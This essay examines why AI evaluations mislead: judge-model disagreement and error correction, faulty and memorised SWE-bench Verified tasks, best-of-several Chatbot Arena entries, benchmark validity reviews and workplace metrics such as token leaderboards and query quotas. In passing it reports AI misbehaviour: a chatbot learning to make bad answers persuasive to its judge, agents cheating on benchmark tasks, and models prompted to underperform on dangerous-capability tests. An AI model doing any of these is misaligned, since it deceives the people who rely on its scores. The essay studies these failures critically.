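One cited study found almost no agreement between model judges on absolute scores, with a reliability of 0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. If one judge gives three answers 8, 7 and 6 and another gives them 5, 4 and 3, every score differs but the ranking is the same, so a developer choosing the best answer could use either judge. A hospital that rejects any answer below 6 would accept all three answers from the first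 judge and none from the second.

Adding judges is most useful when they make different mistakes. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa chose models of different sizes and specialities for this reason. A count of how often the judges make the same mistake on answers that experts have already graded is better evidence of independence than the models' different names.

### Checking the judge against experts

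Chen and colleagues used an AI assistant for the first round of classification in their study of how well papers on self-improving AI support their claims. To test the assistant, a person independently classified a random sample of 30 papers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 items, and a third reader, who didn't know which answer was whose, sided with the person on 174 of the 177.

A third reader showed that nearly all the errors were on one side. Without that check, an agreement rate of about 80 percent might have seemed acceptable. This imbalance may have affected the results. Of the 90 papers that described their own systems as self-improving, 60 percent reported a test on tasks not used to develop the system, compared with 45 percent in the human-checked sample. The sample is small, so the gap could be due to chance, but the lower figure is the safer estimate.

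Once experts have graded a sample, a developer can use the judge's error rates to correct its scores for everything else. Suppose experts find that a judge accepts 90 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad ones. If g is the true share of good answers, the share the judge accepts is:

accepted = 0.9g + 0.4(1 − g)

Rearranging gives g = (accepted − 0.4) / 0.5, so if the judge accepts 70 percent of a chatbot's answers, 60 percent are actually good.

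The correction stops working when the judge's error rates change. For example, the developer might train the chatbot on this judge's verdicts, and the chatbot might learn to make bad answers more persuasive. The share of good answers is still 60 percent, but the judge now accepts 60 percent of the bad ones, so it accepts 78 percent of all answers. The old formula gives an estimate of 76 percent good answers, so the developer sees a 16-point gain that doesn't exist.

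Experts therefore need to grade a fresh sample after each round of training, including answers that the judge accepted. This is expensive, and it still depends on the experts being right. In the toxicity experiments, the annotators were the human reference, and they misjudged text written in dialect until they were told which dialect it was.

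## Benchmarks that mis-rank the models they test

AI companies use coding benchmark scores as evidence that one model is better than another, but the scores can put a worse model above a better one. A computer runs each model's program and checks whether it works. This seems to avoid the problem of biased graders, but the checks can be wrong. A company can also test a model several times and publish only the best result.

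### How a model gets its rank

Benchmark makers collect tasks, often from exams, websites or older benchmarks, and write the instructions and the marking rule. Whoever runs the benchmark connects each model to a scaffold, software that lets it open files and run commands, and decides how many attempts the model gets. A grader marks the answers, and a leaderboard sorts the models by their average marks.

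A better scaffold or an extra attempt can raise the same model's score, so results from different testers aren't always comparable. Labs often test their own models. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a new set of coding results partly because they weren't self-reported by the labs.

Chance can also affect the ranking when scores are close. Suppose two models take the same 500-question test, and one gets 410 right and the other 400. On 50 of the questions, only one model is right: the first on 30 and the second on 20. Two equally good models would split 50 such questions at least that unevenly about 20 percent of the time, but a leaderboard would still rank one above the other.

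Many people act on these rankings. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that technology executives quote their benchmark scores to shareholders, and that one surprising result shook global stock markets. OpenAI uses coding scores in its Preparedness Framework, which helps it decide whether a model is safe to release. In their review, Fernandez-Llorca and other European Commission researchers point out that companies also use benchmarks to attract customers, and that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in its rules on the accuracy of high-risk systems and on which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

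### Correct code that failed the test

The coding benchmark SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each comes with a report of the problem and the change that fixed it. The model gets the report and the old code, and must write its own fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model isn't given. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

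Some of these problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. In August 2024 it released 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard benchmark for new models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

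| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentioned that name. A model could solve the problem and still fail for giving its function a different name.

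The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it covered, or 59.4 percent. Those 82 are 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems, though the true share of faulty problems may be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

A model could pass some benchmark tasks if it had already seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

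To look for more of this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID. This is unsurprising because the projects are public and developers train models on public code.

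Unfair tests don't necessarily change the ranking. If they reject one correct fix in ten from every model, a model that deserves 80 percent gets 72 and one that deserves 70 gets 63. Memory is more likely to change the order, because some models may have seen more of the answers than others. Here are two invented models, one of which remembers the hidden details of 31 faulty problems:

| | Sound problems solved (of 418) | Faulty problems passed (of 82) | Score on all 500 | Score on sound problems |
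|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 380 | 0 | 76.0% | 90.9% |
| Model B | 365 | 31 | 79.2% | 87.3% |

Model B leads on the full benchmark, but removing the faulty problems reverses the order. OpenAI documented the unfair tests and the remembered answers, and found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. It didn't publish a corrected ranking, so we can only infer that the benchmark misranked real models. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

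OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of memorised answers, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the 731 public problems broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent. On that estimate, the best models, which had already reached 80.3 percent, must have passed at least a third of the broken problems. Some of the broken problems had tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix, so broken problems can raise scores as well as lower them.

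### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even a perfect test of whether code works would miss much of what programmers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites experiments by the research organisation METR in which models with high scores on older benchmarks often wrote changes that a project's maintainers wouldn't accept. The paper's own benchmark, FrontierCode, measures whether a maintainer would merge the change into the project.

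Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the 150 tasks in the first version and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also decided what would make them reject a change. A model's code has to solve the problem without breaking anything else, and may also have to leave unrelated files alone or follow the project's conventions. Code that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other requirements it meets.

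The grading combines ordinary tests with checks by a language model. One program adapts the tests to the model's function names, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. The task writers also tried to write bad code that would pass and good code that would fail. Agents sometimes pass in ways a benchmark's makers didn't intend, although *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

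On FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 13.4 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3 percent. In October 2026, Cognition, the benchmark's developer, released FrontierCode 2.0, which still grades changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave Claude Fable 5.2 the highest score in its comparison, 49.1 percent. The two Claude scores come from different versions of the benchmark, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much Claude improved.

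FrontierCode has its own problem with strict requirements. In one task, the model has to write a function for warning messages and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same message, but the change failed because a later edit to the function could send the lines to different places. A maintainer would have good reason to ask for a revision, but whether the change deserves a score of zero depends on whether the benchmark is supposed to measure working code or code that a maintainer would accept without changes.

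Cognition sells a coding agent, so its claims about its benchmark's accuracy need outside checking. The announcement reports 81 percent fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro in one place, but 81 percent fewer grading errors of all kinds than other leading benchmarks in another. Cognition sensibly keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them, but this makes checking harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates that version "Not enough info".

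### Publishing the best of several scores

Even if the test has no faults, a company can improve its rank by entering a model more than once and publishing only the best result. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, but by chance it scores either 1,190 or 1,210, with equal probability. If the company enters it once, its expected score is 1,200. If the company enters two identical copies, the better score is 1,210 unless both are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected score rises to 1,205. With five copies, it is about 1,209.

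Real errors usually follow something closer to a bell curve. The expected gain is then the standard error, which measures the typical size of the luck, multiplied by a number that grows with the number of entries:

| Identical entries | Multiplier | Gain if the standard error is 6.3 points | Gain if it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 20 |
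| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 22 |

FrontierCode slightly favors models with more levels of reasoning effort, because it tests each model at every available level and reports its best score. Each extra level is another chance to score high by luck, though averaging five runs at each level reduces the effect.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found companies making multiple entries on a much larger scale in Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 percent of their matches.

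The researchers combined records of 2 million matches, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also used the site repeatedly to identify models that companies were testing under false names. Meta had 27 of these on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The companies didn't have to publish the results of every version they tested.

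Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to see how much a second entry could help. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

### The Arena's reply

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between them was ordinary statistical noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. But this doesn't refute Singh and colleagues, because a company exploits that noise when it publishes the copy that happened to score higher.

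The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points.

A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate of the gain from luck alone. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, the standard error of the share of wins is 0.5/√3,000, or 0.9 percentage points. Near an even match, one Arena point is worth about 0.14 percentage points, so the standard error of the score is about 6.3 points. The table gives a gain of 14 points for 50 identical entries, close to LMArena's 11. A gain of 100 points from 10 entries would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, so the simulation presumably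 used versions that differed widely in quality.

If one version really is better, choosing it isn't cheating, and LMArena argues that helping companies find their best models is part of a benchmark's purpose. The effect of luck on a score also shrinks as new votes come in. If luck adds 12 points to a model's score after 3,000 votes, it adds only about 6 after another 3,000 new votes. But interest in a new model is probably highest at its launch, before those votes arrive.

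LMArena promised that if a provider tests more than ten versions of a model in parallel, it will mark the model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes. A provider that tests exactly ten avoids the label, although by the same calculation the best of ten identical entries would gain about 12 points from luck after 2,000 votes. Singh and colleagues propose publishing every result, which would close this loophole because readers could see all ten scores.

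A more serious problem is that the version people like best in short conversations may not be the most useful one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, but users were puzzled because it didn't seem that good. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality", which may explain the discrepancy. New votes can't correct this because voters are rating the version on the leaderboard, not the one customers use.

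Companies with more entries also collect more of the visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model judge instead of human votes. The experiment doesn't establish how much a company would gain on the Arena itself, but it suggests that training on Arena requests improves performance on similar ones.

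Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider can enter many versions. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic labs, which they take as a sign that only some providers knew this was allowed. The unequal use of private testing is well documented, but the reason for it and any resulting loss to customers are not.

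### What 445 benchmarks measure

The problems with SWE-bench and Chatbot Arena could be exceptions, so a larger sample is useful. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see how well their makers had justified them. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, then a language model and later 29 expert reviewers removed those that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark.

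The reviewers answered 21 questions about each remaining paper, including what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from and how it scored the answers:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Reuses data from other benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
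| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence that the score measures what it should | 53.4% |

Of the papers that gave a definition, nearly half used a contested one, as with "harmlessness". Some tasks were also a poor sample of the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it may not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

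They make eight recommendations: define what the benchmark measures, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, disclose the limits of reused data, plan for models having seen the answers, report statistical uncertainty, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the score measures what it should. Reporting statistical uncertainty would probably be the easiest, since a benchmark's makers already have the data they need.

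The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. The review documents weak evidence for many rankings, but it doesn't establish how many are wrong, because a badly justified benchmark may still rank models correctly.

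In a European Commission review, Fernandez-Llorca and six colleagues started from well-known critiques of benchmarks and followed the citations to about 100 works from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Because they looked for criticism, the collection can't show how common each fault is. It is more useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong. They sort the faults into nine groups, from poor records of how people made the data to commercial pressure and deliberate gaming.

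In one cited study, a model seemed good at finding collapsed lungs on X-rays, but it had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance was more than 20 percent lower on images without drains. A hospital that trusted the original score might miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. In another study, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published on a coding competition website before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems added later.

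A company might also want a low score if a high one would bring stricter regulation. Researchers have shown that they can prompt models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while still doing well on tests of harmless ones. These experiments show that such deception is possible, but not that any company has used it to avoid regulation. The review concludes that benchmarks can't be regulators' main evidence that AI is safe, which seems right given how little outsiders can check. In one sample of 24 benchmarks, only four came with the software needed to repeat the results.

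### When rankings survive bad scores

Hardt accepts most of these criticisms but still defends benchmarks. He argues that their main product is the ranking, which can be right even when the scores are wrong.

His best evidence comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Quanta Magazine credits a neural network's victory there in 2012 with starting the deep learning revolution. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order, although a model's actual accuracy usually changes from one dataset to another. *ImageNot* (2024) also found that accuracy on either dataset was a good predictor of how well a model could adapt to a third.

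This worked in the ImageNot experiment, where every model learned from the same pictures, but companies train language models on different and often secret data. A weaker language model may rank higher because its training included more material that resembled the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to restore equal preparation. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained 61 models on the practice questions before testing them. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks put about 88 percent of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76 percent. Agreement improved for 274 of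 the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

This is strong evidence that unequal preparation caused much of the disagreement. It is weaker evidence about the leading models, because the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters and most of the benchmarks were multiple choice. Outsiders also can't easily retrain a company's private model. The method measures what a model could do after extra training, but many buyers will use the model as it is. The published version of *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) accepts that ordinary testing is still useful for those buyers.

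Hardt's second condition is that the benchmark tests one task. Combining several tasks can make the order of the best models depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on three tests out of five, so A has the better average rank. A third model, C, then joins and comes last on the three tests that A wins, and behind B but ahead of A on the other two. A's average rank is now 1.8 and B's is 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

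Hardt also needs graders that can recognise a good answer, which gets harder as models become better than the people and models grading them. When a new model is at least as good as its judge, he writes, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias helps no more than doubling the number of answers with reliable human grades would.

Agreement between benchmarks also can't rule out a fault they all share. If every coding benchmark ignored whether code was easy to maintain, they could agree perfectly and still favour a model whose code maintainers would reject. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes between a benchmark as a compass, which only has to point researchers in the right direction, and as a certificate that a model has reached some standard. Hardt's defence is mostly about benchmarks used as compasses. A company choosing between coding models could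 reasonably start with the one that came first on FrontierCode's hardest tasks. But if it wanted to merge that model's changes without review, the 13.4 percent would matter much more than its rank.

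## Productivity scores at work

A company that picks a coding model by its benchmark score may then score the engineers who use it. People can respond by shifting their effort to whatever the score counts, and economists worked out the consequences long before language models existed.

### Counted and uncounted work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers the case of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker's time and attention are limited, so a bonus for the measured tasks can pull effort away from the others. This can happen even if the measure is accurate and the worker never cheats.

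Suppose someone in customer support has eight hours to divide between closing complaints, which counts toward their productivity score, and finding out why the same complaints keep coming back, which doesn't. If they spend a hours on the first and b hours on the second, the value to the company is √(ab), so either kind of work is worth little without the other.

| Hours on counted work | Hours on uncounted work | Change in score | Value | Change in value |
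|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | | 4.00 | |
| 5 | 3 | +25% | 3.87 | −3% |
| 6 | 2 | +50% | 3.46 | −13% |
| 7 | 1 | +75% | 2.65 | −34% |
| 8 | 0 | +100% | 0 | −100% |

Moving the first hour barely hurts the company, so a manager who tries a small bonus may reasonably conclude that the bonus is harmless. Each further hour moved raises the score by the same amount but does more damage than the last.

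In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for the counted task is proportional to

value of an extra hour of a − k × value of an extra hour of b

where k is the number of hours of b that the worker gives up for each extra hour of a. With a value of √(ab), an extra hour of a is worth about ½√(b/a) and an extra hour of b about ½√(a/b). At four hours each, both are worth ½. Since k is 1 in an eight-hour day, the best bonus is zero. The full formula also shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy, because the worker's pay would then depend partly on luck.

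But the best bonus isn't always zero. If the worker starts with one hour on a and seven on b, an extra hour of a is worth 1.32 and an extra hour of b only 0.19. A bonus that moves this worker to four hours of each raises the value by 51 percent, from 2.65 to 4. An employer therefore needs to know how people divide their time now, which is hard to find out when half of the work isn't counted.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job. One employee could close complaints for a bonus while another investigates their causes on a fixed salary.

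### Workers scored by software

*The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score* (Kantor and Sundaram, The New York Times, 2022) reported that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked the productivity of individual workers. At UnitedHealth, software marked social workers as idle while they counselled patients in drug treatment centres, because they weren't typing. Allina Health, a hospital group in Minnesota, gave its hospice chaplains productivity points. A visit to a dying patient could earn as little as one point, a funeral earned 1.75 points, and a phone call to grieving relatives 0.25.

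The social workers' score was wrong even if they worked exactly as before. The chaplains' score also changed how they worked, since one admitted to making quick visits to patients to collect points. An employer could fix the first problem by recording counselling as work, but the second would remain as long as chaplains earned the same points for a short visit as for a long one.

Houston's school district used "value-added" scores in deciding whether to dismiss teachers, and teachers challenged their scores in court. The scores compare pupils' test results with a prediction based on their earlier results, and they can be very noisy. If pupils' results vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for a class of 25 has a standard error of 3 points, so a teacher whose pupils average 4 points below the prediction may have been unlucky.

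In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. The company that calculated the scores kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't check their own results. The district also accepted that correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims and didn't rule that the scores were invalid. The district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

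Newer monitoring collects far more than test results. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its decision to lay off about 8,000 people. Their complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), alleges that Meta used activity monitoring and records of AI use, among other things, to rank staff and choose whom to dismiss. According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*, the complaint also describes a program that recorded keystrokes, screens, messages and location on company devices.

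The employees say that these systems penalised people for taking medical or family leave. Holland & Hart, a law firm, points out that somebody who takes 12 weeks of leave will necessarily produce less than a colleague who works throughout. If two engineers each make 10 code changes per week worked, then over 26 weeks the one who works throughout makes 260 and the one who takes 12 weeks of leave makes 140. The second engineer's total is 46 percent lower, even though both made changes at the same weekly rate while working.

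Nobody has yet proved that Meta ranked people by totals like these. Meta replied that humans made all the layoff decisions, according to Euronext. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a manager who trusts a skewed ranking will pass on its errors.

The employees rely on American disability, pregnancy and family leave laws, which restrict what an employer may do with a score but don't stop it from recording keystrokes. California's 2021 law on warehouse quotas requires employers to tell workers their quotas and bars quotas that would make them miss legally required breaks. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024) goes further for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. It bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and only a human may decide to close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December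 2026 to write the directive into national law. It doesn't cover ordinary office staff, so it wouldn't help an engineer at Meta.

### The token leaderboards of 2026

Companies that had spent heavily on AI began to score employees on how much they used it. They usually counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Token counts are easy to collect, but they measure only how much text the model processed, and a useless request can use as many tokens as a useful one.

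A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days, Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens, or about 700 million each. The top user used about 281 billion, about 400 times the average, according to *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

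Meta hasn't published what it paid for the 60.2 trillion tokens, and nobody knows how many of them were wasted. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, put their cost at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens, and guessed that Meta might have paid upwards of $100 million after discounts. Huxiu assumed $5 per million when it valued the top user's tokens at $1.4 million. At that rate, Meta's total would be about $300 million.

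An engineer at Microsoft, which had a similar dashboard, told Gergely about asking AI questions that the documentation already answered, even though the replies took ten times as long. The engineer also had AI build prototypes of features that nobody intended to use, then threw them away. The engineer was fairly new and wanted only to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to top the rankings.

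Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another, and let them look up what their colleagues spent. Many engineers aimed to spend slightly more than the average. Not everyone can be above average, so the target keeps rising. If everyone aims for 5 percent more than last month's average, spending rises by 80 percent in a year, even if no one is trying to spend the most.

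Amazon set a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, and tracked their token use on internal leaderboards. In the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, employees describe colleagues who gave AI agents unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. Amazon had told staff that it wouldn't use the figures in performance evaluations, but several believed, with some reason, that their managers were watching anyway. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* reports that one employee began automating pointless prompts after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough.

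Meta's leaderboard came down in April 2026, within two days of a news report about it. Amazon closed its own, KiroRank, on 29 May and told Fortune (2026) that it had been a trial version that only some employees used. Amazon officially announced that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. A senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." In October, the company published guidelines warning engineers that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

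Some executives still defend heavy use. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, quotes Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, as saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became five to ten times more productive. That may well be true of this engineer, but an average engineer who spends as much won't necessarily become as productive, particularly if the easiest way to spend that much is to leave an agent running overnight.

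Another theory, from a long-serving Meta engineer, was that the company wanted to train its next coding model on records of people using AI. If so, the leaderboard worked better than it seemed to, although records of people using tokens on pointless tasks would make poor training data.

### A quota of 200 questions a month

The leaderboard stories come mostly from anonymous employees, who can't say how common the gaming was. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has much better evidence, because a Chinese medical-device company provided the text and time of every question its staff asked an internal AI assistant.

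The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025, and by the end of the month only 14.8 percent had tried it. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1 percent had used the assistant.

But employees were plainly trying to meet the quota. Among those who used the assistant in a given month, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month. Gong and colleagues found that 31 percent of the queries either repeated one the same employee had already asked that month or had nothing to do with work. The real share of queries submitted only to fill the quota was probably higher, since employees could also ask sensible-looking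 questions whose answers they didn't need.

In July, after complaints that the quota took too much time, headquarters halved it to 100. It did so without looking at what people were asking. Some branches made the change at once, others did so months later, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two quotas in the same month:

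| | Effect of halving the quota |
|---|---|
| All queries, per employee per month | −28.7 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Sales per salesperson | +7% |

Queries fell by 30 percent, and about 90 percent of the lost queries were junk. A manager who judged the programme by its query count would have called it a failure. The comparison is close to a substitution test, because the assistant and the employees stayed the same and only the target changed.

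The sales result is the least certain. It covers salespeople in only eight branches, and the published standard error is consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 1 to 14 percent. Gong and colleagues can't tell why sales rose. Salespeople may have spent the time they saved on customers, as the model of counted and uncounted work would predict, or they may have used the assistant better. The experiment also doesn't show what would have happened with no quota.

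### More code than releases

Companies that give up counting tokens often count code instead, and many claims about how much AI speeds up programming also rely on counts of code. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, quotes Scott Wu, whose company sells a coding agent, recommending that employers rank people by output. This is better than ranking them by tokens, because companies want software, but employers still have to decide which output to count.

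Programmers save their work in small bundles called commits. When a change is ready, they open a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the change and merge it into the project. Eventually somebody packages the project as a release that people can install. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured each of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier:

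| Output | Multiple of the earlier level, with all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The same tools make developers look 17 or 1.3 times as productive, depending on what the employer counts. The difference can arise without anyone gaming the metric. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release.

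Their model combines the output of one stage with the human effort at the next. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, and both start at 1, the formula is

output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output by 24 percent, and an infinite amount would raise it by only 26 percent. A company in this position would gain more from hiring another reviewer than from writing code faster.

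Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps grew, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

Releases and downloads are also imperfect measures. One release can contain a single bug fix or a year of new features, so developers might be putting more into each. The data also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which may account for much of the benefit. Three months is also a short time for a new app to gain users. The 30 percent figure is a better guide to what reached users than the 180 percent rise in commits, but it could still be too low.

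### Twice as many pull requests

The count could mislead even without those developers having a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that did set one. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

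He and colleagues found that pull requests had grown, which suggests that engineers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to raise their scores. The median pull request went from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Output barely moved when the target was announced but rose when each developer started to use AI, so the timing doesn't suggest gaming either. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

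The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, didn't rise. This is strong evidence against a simple story of gaming. It is weaker evidence that the code was good, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and people were reading less of the code. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end, as the company had also grown. Applying He and colleagues' percentages gives roughly these numbers:

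| Human review | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold. Automated reviewers filled the gap, and by the end they covered 84 percent of pull requests. Whether this matters depends on how good the automated reviewers are, which the study didn't measure. The company's chosen metric would have been the same whether their reviews were good or bad.

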